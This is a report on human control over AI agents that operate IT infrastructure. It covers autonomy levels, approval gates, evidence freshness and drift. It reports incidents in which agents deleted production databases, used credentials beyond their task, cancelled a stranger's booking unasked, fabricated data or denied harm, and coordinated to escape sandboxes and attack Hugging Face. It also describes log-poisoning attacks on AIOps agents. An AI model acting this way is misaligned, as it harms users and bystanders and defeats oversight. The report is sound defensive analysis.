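# Keeping human control over AI agents that operate IT infrastructure

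## What does human control over an infrastructure agent mean?

An operational agent is a system that uses a language model to read the state of an organisation's IT infrastructure, plan over several steps and call tools, some of which may change that infrastructure. The infrastructure is the servers, databases, networks and cloud services that run the organisation's software. Companies use these agents to find out why a service has slowed down or to draft a firewall change, and some let the agent make the change itself. Human control means that people keep authority over changes to the infrastructure, even when the agent does most of the investigating.

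### What operations teams do, and what an agent does differently

Most operations work depends on monitoring. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) sort monitoring data into metrics (measurements such as processor load or network delay), logs (records of events such as error messages), and traces (which follow one request through all the services that handle it). When a measurement crosses a limit, an alert goes to the engineer on call and incident response begins. The engineer tries to get the service working again and to find the cause, often in that order. Teams also change configuration, the settings that control how machines and programs behave, and deploy new versions of software to production, the live systems that customers use. If a new version causes problems, a rollback returns the system to an earlier working state.

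Teams automated parts of this work long before language models. A script runs the commands its author wrote, in the order the author chose. A runbook is a written procedure for a known problem, and many tools can start one automatically when a particular alert fires. In 2016 the research firm Gartner introduced the term AIOps for the use of machine learning on operations data. According to Zhang and colleagues, that generation of tools mostly did no more than route an incident to the right team or recommend a fix.

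Unlike a script, an agent chooses its next step. Raynovich's *Agentic Infrastructure Operations*, a primer sponsored by the automation vendor Itential, describes an agent as working towards a goal, selecting its own tools, changing course in response to results, and repeating until it reaches the goal or gives up. For example, a script might delete old log files whenever a disk passes 90% full. An agent with the same alert might look at what filled the disk, find a faulty program writing the same error thousands of times a minute, and restart that program, but it might also delete the wrong directory.

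A reviewer can read a script before it runs and see every command in it, but an agent's commands do not exist until it is running. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people therefore have to judge an agent's work while it runs, because nobody can list all the action sequences of a system designed to work without step-by-step instructions, thorough testing of multi-step behaviour is too expensive for most deployers, and checking only the final output misses errors. This argument holds for the agent's choice of steps but is weaker for their effects, and much of the design guidance relies on that difference. An organisation that cannot list every sequence can still list the agent's tools and restrict what each one can do.

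### Four abilities

People have control over an operational agent when they can know what it sees, decide what it changes, stop or reverse a change, and establish afterwards who was responsible. They need all four abilities. An engineer who can approve a change but cannot inspect the logs behind it has to approve it on trust. Being able to inspect everything is also not enough if the engineer has no way to halt the agent.

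Google has built a counterpart to each. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how the company uses agents in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running. The agents log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered and their reasons for choosing an action. Engineers approve critical changes. A "Red Button" lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval across all of Google's systems. Each action is recorded under a unique agent identity, separate from any person's, and nobody can alter the record. Because this is Google's account of its own system, it is better evidence that such controls can be built than that they prevent harm.

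Human control does not require a person to approve every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats step-by-step approval as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action. People can also make decisions in advance, for example by allowing an agent to restart a particular web server at most twice an hour, with something outside the agent enforcing the limit. The broader the rule, the more it leaves to the agent, and a standing permission to fix whatever is broken leaves the agent to decide nearly everything.

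TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* quotes Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who expects even this arrangement to be temporary. He thinks operators will eventually want the human out of the loop because people slow everything down. That is a serious objection to individual approvals, but a much weaker one to a stop button or a good record, because neither delays anything while the agent is working properly.

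### Four principles

The design guidance for these agents comes down to four principles, each of which protects one ability more than the others.

- Ground the agent in the current state of the live system, and let people see what it saw. This protects the ability to know what the agent sees.
- Keep suggestions separate from actions, so that a proposal changes nothing until it passes a gate, which is a check outside the agent. This lets people decide what is changed, and lets them stop a bad change before it starts.
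- Route every action through the identity and audit controls that the organisation already has. This makes it possible to establish who was responsible, and it gives administrators a familiar way to cut an agent off.
- Avoid dependence on one vendor. A company that cannot leave its supplier has a limited ability to stop using that supplier's agent, however many stop buttons the product has.

The fit is not perfect. Reversal in particular has no principle of its own, and it depends partly on things outside the agent, such as whether the old version still exists and whether anyone kept a copy of the data. TechTarget mentions an agent that deleted production databases together with their backups, which leaves a rollback command nothing to restore. Separating suggestion from action helps because somebody can ask how to undo a change before the agent makes it. *Large Language Models for Agentic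 NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that run networks and IT services, recommends giving the reviewer the rollback steps, and the conditions that trigger them, along with the proposed change.

### Older rules behind the principles

Most of these practices predate AI agents. Separation of duties comes from bookkeeping, where the clerk who requests a payment does not also approve it. Software teams apply the same rule when they forbid engineers from approving their own changes. Change management requires a record of each change to a live system, including its purpose, its approver and a plan for undoing it. Least privilege, a computer security principle since the 1970s, gives an account only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it requires them.

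Agents make all of these rules harder to apply. If an agent runs under an engineer's own login, the records show the engineer and the agent as one identity, and the agent inherits every permission the engineer has built up over the years. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that Google therefore forbids agents to use their developers' standing credentials and grants agents access only on demand. Agents can also propose changes too quickly for existing reviews. A change board that meets once a week is designed for changes that can wait a week, but an agent may have a new proposal every few minutes.

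### Four levels of autonomy

How much control people need to exercise depends on what the agent may do. Bilal and colleagues define four autonomy levels by the agent's permissions and the checks around it, whichever model it runs on. They write level *k* as a contract with five parts,

$$C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k),$$

where $T_k$ is the set of tools the agent may use, $R_k$ the evidence it must collect, $G_k$ the gates it cannot bypass, $U_k$ the duties of gradual release, rollback and audit, and $B_k$ its budgets for cost, time and risk. The tools divide further into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. An agent can therefore hold permission to draft a change without permission to apply it.

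| Level | What the agent may do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Links to sources, removal of sensitive data, rate limits |
| Analyst with tools | Also run diagnostic queries and rank possible causes | Citations to tool results, stopping rules, handover to a person when uncertain |
| Planner with limited write access | Also draft changes and apply them through a few approved tools | Policy checks, staged release, rollback plan, signed change record |
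| Closed-loop controller | Make and verify changes continuously within narrow bounds | Strict limits on action, automatic rollback, constant monitoring, periodic audits |

The important boundary lies between the analyst and the planner, because the planner is the first level with any executing tools. An agent's mistake below this boundary mostly wastes an engineer's time, but the same mistake above it can take a service down. Bilal and colleagues find that research evidence also becomes scarcer above the boundary.

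Google's scale, from L0 to L4, is based instead on who performs each function. At L1 the software investigates, and a person approves and makes the change. At L2 the software makes the change after a person approves it. At L3 it acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations, and at L4 it handles a whole incident through several steps. The two scales don't match level for level, since a planner with limited write access could be at L2 or L3. That label alone therefore doesn't show whether anyone approves the change. An autonomy level is best read as a property of an action in a given situation, because one product can work at several levels. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, and that a separate control layer moves a request from L3 down to L2 when the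 risk looks unusually high.

### How far organisations have gone in 2026

Agents are common in IT operations, but only a minority of organizations let them change live systems unsupervised. Bob Laliberte of theCUBE Research surveyed 330 IT professionals about AI in networking in May 2026. TechTarget reports that 60% used recommendations together with automation that a person triggers, and 28.5% used autonomous actions, up from about 20% in earlier rounds. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives a similar figure from VentureBeat's August survey of 140 readers and panel members, in which 27% already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human review and 35% ruled this out for the foreseeable future.

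The 27% and 28.5% figures agree partly by luck, since the questions differed and VentureBeat's respondents selected themselves. VentureBeat also found that, among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed unreviewed production changes or were building towards them fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The July and August surveys reached different people, so the fall is weak evidence that attitudes changed across the industry.

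Surveys outside operations have similar findings. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) covers 1,100 developers and other professionals. It found that 59% used agents at work in April, up from 31% in 2025, and that 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study across many fields, found that 68% of deployed agents run for fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that figure may be out of date.

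Vendors' surveys tend to show more adoption, and their sponsors sell tools for the problems they describe. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 919 leaders for *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026*, and 72% said they use agents for IT operations and DevOps, the practice of joining operations to software development. Ivanti, which sells IT management software, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals, and 47% reported AI restarting services by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026). Ivanti asked about AI in general, so some of those restarts may come from older automation. Formal control can also be weak in practice: 85% of the same respondents said every agent in their IT organisation had a named owner, but only 42% said this accountability held up.

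ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* reports that Riverbed, another monitoring vendor, found that 90% of organisations want autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% do not want AI making operational decisions without human approval. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 19% of respondents' IT operations are currently automated, though ITPro presents what seems to be the same result as one in five organisations, rather than a share of operations. About half of respondents (51%) said they lacked enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability.

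Infrastructure agents are widely used, but most AI projects in the field do not fully succeed. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 infrastructure and operations leaders in late 2025 and found that 28% of AI projects in their field fully succeeded and 20% failed outright. The leaders saw failures most often in automatic repair, self-healing infrastructure and agent-managed workflows, which are the uses that need write access.

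### A checkout service at 14:05

A hypothetical but ordinary incident shows why these choices matter. At 14:02 an online shop deploys version 42 of its checkout service, which takes orders and payments. By 14:05 the share of requests that fail has risen from 0.2% to 6%. An alert reaches the on-call engineer, who asks an operational agent for help.

The agent's response depends on its autonomy level. A read-only assistant can fetch the deployment record and the error chart. An analyst can also query the logs and traces and rank the possible causes. A planner can draft a rollback to version 41 and apply it once the gates have passed. A closed-loop controller whose bounds allow rollback could restore version 41 before the engineer opens a dashboard, whether or not version 42 was at fault.

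## What has gone wrong when agents could change live systems?

The agents in the checkout example can at worst roll back a version that was not at fault. Real agents with write access have done more damage, mostly by deleting things. Four of the five cases below concern infrastructure, and the other concerns a gym's booking system. In three of the four infrastructure cases, somebody lost a production database and eventually got it back.

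### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent was also instructed to show every proposed change before making it. But the agent still had credentials for the production database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to the agent's development work using the same database as the live site.

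The agent ran commands that deleted the data. *SNARE* (2026), a study of overeager coding agents, puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. According to Lemkin, the agent then fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. Vanlightly, a software blogger, writes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack adds that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", as California Insider reported in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

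The missing control was a barrier between development and production. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. The case is good evidence that an instruction alone cannot be relied on to stop an agent, though it is weak evidence of permanent loss.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December, some engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, resolve a problem without intervening, according to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Kiro's chosen fix was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them.

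The result was a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon says the interruption affected one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. The incident was much smaller than the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which involved no AI agent. In its public reply, Amazon does not explain how engineers restored the service, but it lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards.

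The employees said the change went ahead without a second person's approval, which would normally have been required. Amazon instead blames "misconfigured access controls", and told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. But Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and its new peer review adds the check that the employees said was missing. The case therefore supports requiring a second approval for destructive changes, whichever side is right about the cause.

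### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to put a new website on AWS using the same setup that ran his DataTalks.Club course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The agent could run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file and treats anything missing from the file as not yet built. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of existing resources. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied over the files from his old computer. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed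 the whole production platform. It then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and did not stop it.

The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and two and a half years of course submissions. The automatic backups disappeared too. AWS support found one copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had paid for a higher support tier, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

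The setup lacked a manual review of Terraform's plan, protection against deletion, and backups that Terraform could not reach. Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault, and he now runs every destructive command himself. But a person was watching when the agent announced the command that caused the deletion. The agent gave a reason for the command but did not list what it would delete. The case therefore supports showing people the effects of a change more than it supports simply having a person present.

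### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before release. Nobody had deliberately given the agent access to production. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting and recreating a storage volume. According to Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, the agent then found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production storage.

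With one request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. As far as Crane could see, it also deleted all the backups on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental companies lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

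Railway recovered the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. PocketOS had no token limited to the task, and Railway did not delay deletions made through its programming interface (API), although its dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. The case shows that a safeguard on the interface people normally use gives little protection if an agent can use a different one.

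In the three database cases, the data survived mainly because a supplier had a copy or a rollback feature that the customer did not know about or could not see. In July 2026, however, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov's (2026) article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*.

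### A gym waitlist, August 2026

An Australian man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew, who was also fourth on a waitlist, asked whether it was possible to move him to the top.

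Andrew's AI assistant removed the stranger who was first on a gym waitlist. It could do this because it was able to cancel bookings and the gym's software never checked whether a booking belonged to the person cancelling it (The Next Web, *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*). In a message that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild*, the assistant described the removal as a test that "actually went through" and told Andrew he was now third.

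Andrew asked whether something was possible, but the assistant went ahead and did it, and another person lost a place in the gym's queue. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency that advises on cyber security, commented that Andrew had not explicitly approved the action and that the assistant could not reverse it. Nothing checked who owned the booking or whether Andrew wanted somebody else's place cancelled. Infrastructure operators would recognise the mistake. A system that kept proposals separate from execution would have answered Andrew's question without changing the list.

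### AI failure or permission failure?

Amazon says that AI's involvement in the Kiro incident was a coincidence, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Amazon has a product to protect, but the PocketOS incident supports its argument, since a script or a tired engineer with the same token and the wrong volume number would have deleted the same data. George Gerchow, a faculty member at the security research firm IANS, makes a similar point in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026). He was most worried that the agent held credentials that authorised the deletion, and that the same interface also controlled the backups. On this view, agents have exposed old weaknesses in access control for which remedies already exist.

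The objection to this view concerns how the agents came to use their permissions. The PocketOS agent searched for a credential in files unrelated to its task, which no ordinary script does and few engineers would do without asking. Abdelwahab argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that it often has a poor sense of what depends on the thing it is deleting. Railway had an interest in making this argument, since it moves some of the blame away from Railway's interface, but the argument fits the details of the DataTalks.Club and gym cases.

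Amazon's internal papers also seem to conflict with its public position. A briefing note for a March 2026 meeting of its retail engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI.

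Wang and colleagues offer something better than argument, because they tested the causes named in incident reports. They rebuilt each incident offline in two versions. One contained the hazard that the report blamed, such as a test suite connected to the production database, and the other was the same in every respect except that hazard. They then ran agents in both. For a model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

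$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)],$$

where $h$ is the harm, $H$ is the hazard, and $do$ means that the experimenters put the hazard in or took it out themselves. If $\tau_M$ is well above zero, the hazard really does contribute to the harm.

Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, five models from four companies caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. In the replication of the Replit incident, agents wiped the production records in about half of the runs with a shared database and in none of the 15 with a separate one. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%, so choosing another of these models would have helped much less than fixing the environment. These models are no longer the newest, though. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested later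 on 63 of the replications, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same replications.

These results support the permission side on what to fix. They are weaker evidence on whether a person would have made the same mistakes, because the experiment compared only models. The agents' judgement was also clearly part of the cause. Wang and colleagues had a model read 164 harmful runs by two of the agents. In 64 of them, the agent had already received output that revealed the hazard, but in none of the 164 did it name the hazard before acting. The team also tested adding a warning, after each tool result, that stated the hazard and its consequence. With this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only one run in 40 on replications where it had usually failed.

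A much larger incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through cybersecurity tests in sandboxes, environments meant to keep them isolated. Some agents had impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. According to Wang and colleagues, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that one agent had opened, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human attacker directed them. Access control failed here too, because the sandboxes had vulnerabilities, but it is hard to blame the incident only on overly generous permissions, since the agents worked to get past the controls.

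The evidence suggests that Amazon is mostly right about the remedy but wrong to call the agent's involvement a coincidence. Excessive permissions determine how much damage is possible, but the agent affects how often someone attempts the damaging step. An agent can also attempt steps that the person who granted the permissions never imagined.

### The limits of incident reports

These cases don't show how often agents fail, because people publish dramatic incidents and each collection reflects its compiler's purpose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it leaves out ordinary accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records and separates real harm from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. That distinction matters because, in Wang and colleagues' catalogue,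 almost all the demonstrated attacks had an adversary, but 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm had none.

The accounts also come from people and companies with something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro, and its critics in the Financial Times were anonymous employees. Crane had contacted a lawyer. Cyera, which counted 188 cases of damage without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, sells data security products that the number helps to promote. The agents' own "confessions" are even weaker evidence, though headlines often feature them. The Replit agent was wrong about whether its user could recover the data, and Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

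Basic facts in incident reports are often wrong at first. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor with AI-generated text, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. Tom's Hardware published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but the Swedish broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Missing details also make incidents hard to reproduce. Wang's team could not reproduce the cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions, whose reports include little about what happened before the destructive command. Failing to reproduce them does not show that the reports are false.

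The largest gap in the evidence is the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Wang and colleagues counted 63 eligible incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but agent use and press interest also grew over that period. Surveys do not provide this number either. The security vendor Zenity commissioned one from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions. Each organisation counts once, whether this happened in one run or in thousands.

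Near misses mostly go unrecorded too. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose developers had turned off approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of their agents deleted tables from production systems while debugging. Both tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so the organisation lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as security incidents. The agents had the same kind of access that caused the damage at PocketOS, and no external control would have stopped them from deleting the wrong table.

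## How can an agent work from the current state, and how can people see what it saw?

The agent that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform ran its command against a state file whose contents differed from what its user expected. Grounding guards against this kind of mistake by basing an agent's conclusions on current evidence from the live system rather than on memory or assumptions. People have observable context when they can inspect that evidence before and after a decision, which lets them compare the agent's picture of the infrastructure with their own.

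### From a live query to a refusal

Grounding takes four steps.

1. The agent queries the live system for current measurements, recent log entries, the configuration in force and the latest deployments.
2. The software that runs each query labels the result with its source, the time of observation and the version of whatever it describes. Bilal and colleagues would also record how long the item stays valid and whether anything newer exists.
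3. The system ranks sources by trust. If a live query and a wiki page disagree, the query wins.
4. If a required item is missing or too old, the agent may not propose a change. It has to fetch the item again or hand the incident to a person.

The team decides before any incident what information is required. For a rollback, this might include the version now running, the error rate before and after the deployment, and proof that the older version still exists. Bilal and colleagues also want an agent to stop when its observations keep contradicting each other, or when it reaches its query or time limit.

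A large outage often takes the monitoring down too, so the agent may have to refuse just when the engineer most wants help. It can still be useful by reporting which evidence it could not get.

The result of all this querying is an evidence trace, the ordered record of the agent's tool calls and what each returned. Bilal and colleagues write it as

$$E = ((\tau_1, y_1), \dots, (\tau_n, y_n)),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th tool call, including its arguments, and $y_i$ is the output. The order matters because a query that the agent ran after reaching its conclusion cannot have supported that conclusion. A reviewer can also see from the trace what the agent never asked.

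### How each source misleads

No source gives a complete view of a live system. The table is based mainly on Bilal and colleagues' account.

| Source | What it offers | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Details of individual events | Formats vary, and outsiders can write parts of the text |
| Metrics | Regular numbers that are easy to compare | Different faults can produce the same curve |
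| Traces of requests | The path of a request through the services | Systems usually keep only a sample, and some services record nothing |
| Configuration repositories | The settings the team intended | Someone may have changed the live system since |
| Tickets | What people reported, requested and approved | Vague wording, guesses, text from strangers |
| Runbooks | Procedures for known problems | The steps may describe an older system |

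According to Amazon, an engineer in one of the retail incidents it reviewed in March 2026 followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting one engineer's error spread so far, and that may well explain the size of the incident. But the engineer might have doubted the advice if the age of the wiki page had appeared next to it.

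Tools can also fail without reporting an error. An empty log may mean that nothing went wrong, or that the program collecting the log has stopped. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such failures in *RIVA*, using AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark that injects faults into test cloud applications. When they made a monitoring tool return empty text instead of data, a standard agent's success rate fell from 22.2% to 11.1% at locating faults and from 50% to 40% at detecting them.

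Their remedy requires the agent to get results from two different tools before drawing a conclusion. With a broken tool, average success rose from 27.3% to 50.0%. But it also rose from 28.0% to 43.8% when every tool worked, and the team credits most of that gain to splitting the work between two agents, so cross-checking explains only part of the improvement. Cross-checking also fails when both tools read the same cache, because they will agree on the same wrong answer.

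### Drift

Drift, the gap between the recorded configuration and the actual one, affects even well-kept repositories. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* that a team using Terraform has three versions of its configuration: the files that describe the intended setup, Terraform's state file, and the cloud itself, which has no central record and can only be queried one resource at a time.

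Yang and colleagues learned from interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers change live systems directly during emergencies, performance tuning and debugging, and may never update the Terraform files to match. The next Terraform run can then undo an emergency fix, because Terraform treats the files as correct. Terraform detects changes to the resources it manages, but it cannot detect new resources that somebody created outside Terraform.

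Bilal and colleagues write the gap at time $t$ as

$$\Delta_t = d(x_t^{\text{desired}}, x_t^{\text{realised}}),$$

where $d$ can be as simple as a count of differences. Suppose the files specify three checkout servers and an engineer added two more by hand during last week's sale. The gap is two servers, and an agent that relies on the files will overestimate the load on each server by two thirds.

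Cloud providers' audit records can reveal drift. Every change passes through the provider's programming interface, whichever tool the engineer used, and audit services such as AWS CloudTrail record it. Yang and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, built an agent called NSync that reads these records and updates the files to match. In tests on 372 simulated cases of drift, it produced a correct update within three attempts 95% of the time, but only 80% on the first attempt. Someone should therefore check each update before it becomes the official record.

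### Three classes of trust

Bilal and colleagues sort evidence into three classes. Authoritative evidence includes policies written as code, signed configuration baselines and inventory records with a named owner. Advisory evidence includes runbooks, tickets and reports written after incidents. Untrusted evidence includes chat messages, outside documents and any log text that users can influence.

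One log entry can mix these classes. Its timestamp comes from the company's own software, but the web address in it may contain whatever a visitor typed. Classifying each field is therefore safer than classifying each source.

The main rule is that an agent may use untrusted text to form a hypothesis, but not as the only justification for a change. If a customer blames "the update" in a ticket, the agent has good reason to check recent deployments. The deployment record and the error rates can then justify a rollback on their own.

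The supporting evidence must be independent of the untrusted text. An agent's conclusion should not rank above the evidence it is based on, so a second agent's summary of the ticket adds no support. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in four other countries, describes a failure in which one agent invents an output and other agents accept it as true.

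### A record that is 20 minutes old

Version 42 of the checkout service goes live at 14:02. At 14:06, an agent investigating errors in the service checks which version is live and receives a cached record from 13:46, which lists version 41. The agent concludes that nobody has deployed anything since well before the errors began, so it rules out a deployment as the cause and starts looking for a fault at the payment provider.

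The agent's logic was sound, and the record was correct at 13:46. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) calls this a freshness error, meaning that the answer was true when the system retrieved its data but false when the agent used it. If the answer was false at both times, the paper calls it a reasoning error. The paper tested an agent with 180 questions about a simulated company's software licences. With a 28-day-old cache, the agent made 4 freshness errors if the system refreshed its data on a schedule and 45 if it did not. The test did not use infrastructure data, but the mechanism is the same.

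A freshness limit is a maximum age, after which the system rejects an item and fetches it again. Singh and colleagues found that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by how often the data changes, so each kind of data needs its own limit. If changes arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance that a record of age $a$ is out of date is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda a}.$$

A 20-minute-old record of a service with ten deployments a day has about a 13% chance of being wrong, while the chance is close to zero for a list of data centres that changes once a year. The formula understates this chance during an incident, because deployments are a common cause of incidents.

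With a limit of 60 seconds, the software rejects the 13:46 record, queries the live system and learns that version 42 started at 14:02. The agent now has an obvious suspect. A looser limit could have missed it: under a five-minute limit, a record from 14:01:30 would still pass at 14:06 and still be wrong. A better rule during an incident is to accept only deployment records observed after the alert. (The state can change again between approval and execution, so the gate needs its own check.)

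Software outside the model has to enforce the limit on how old a tool result can be. *TRAP* (2026) tested what happens when an agent receives old tool results as if they were new. When the results were very old and their age was not shown, the agent took the wrong action in all ten trials. When the results showed their age and version, it still did in six. Ten trials is a small sample, but it shows that labeling old results does not reliably stop an agent from acting on them.

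The engineer should be able to see all of this at a glance. Besides the proposed change and its rollback plan, Bilal and colleagues would give the reviewer the completed checks and pointers into the evidence trace, rather than a chat transcript. For the checkout incident, the evidence part of the screen might look like this:

| Evidence at 14:06 | Source | Age | Trust class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
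| Version 41 is live | Deployment cache | 20 minutes | Authoritative | Rejected: too old |
| Version 42 is live since 14:02 | Live query | 4 seconds | Authoritative | Accepted |
| Failed requests rose from 0.2% to 6% | Metrics | 30 seconds | Authoritative | Accepted |
| "Your card provider is down" | Customer ticket | 2 minutes | Untrusted | Hypothesis only |
| Database changes made by version 42 | None | None | None | Missing |

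The missing item may matter most, because version 41 might be unable to read orders that version 42 has stored in a new format. The screen and the agent's evidence should both include that consequence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, warnings that left out the consequence worked less well, and agents that received them still caused harm in 58% to 82% of runs.

### When the evidence is planted

Attackers can write some of the evidence an agent reads. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. Tickets and shared documents are easy places to put such text. Logs are too, because many programs record parts of the requests they receive, and anyone can send a request to a public website.

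Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, studied a subtler version of this attack. Their simulated attacker had no inside access and planted false diagnoses instead of commands. Each diagnosis gave a plausible cause for the errors in the logs and a remedy that would weaken the system, such as reverting to a software version with a known security hole. The attacker also triggered enough errors to set off an alert, which led the agent to read the logs.

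The team tested every combination of three test applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful remedies, running each of the 36 combinations five times. The agents chose the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 trials. The team also tried ordinary planted commands on the setup where the main attack worked best. These never succeeded, and the agent often recognised them as an attack.

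Some agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details. In one case, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker did not know, and included it in its report. A reviewer who checked the version would have found it correct, but the only evidence for the claimed cause was log text that a stranger could write. Reviewers need to see the evidence for the cause itself.

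Both of those models are old, and newer ones resist planted commands much better. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real attacks found on the code-hosting site GitHub. Four of the five models tested never carried out the planted instruction, while the fifth, a small, fast model, did so in about one case in five. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 runs with untrusted instructions, but in 26% of runs with no attacker. However, planted commands had already failed against GPT-4o, so these results provide little evidence about whether current models would reject a well-made false diagnosis.

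Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, which replaces the parts of telemetry that outsiders can write with neutral placeholders before the agent reads it. It blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. This works because telemetry follows fixed templates and a diagnosis rarely depends on what a visitor typed. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that removing suspicious characters makes general-purpose agents much less useful, because they need web addresses and file paths, which contain those characters. Tickets have the same problem because they are useful mainly for their free text, so the rule on untrusted evidence has to provide most of the protection there.

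### Evidence is not explanation

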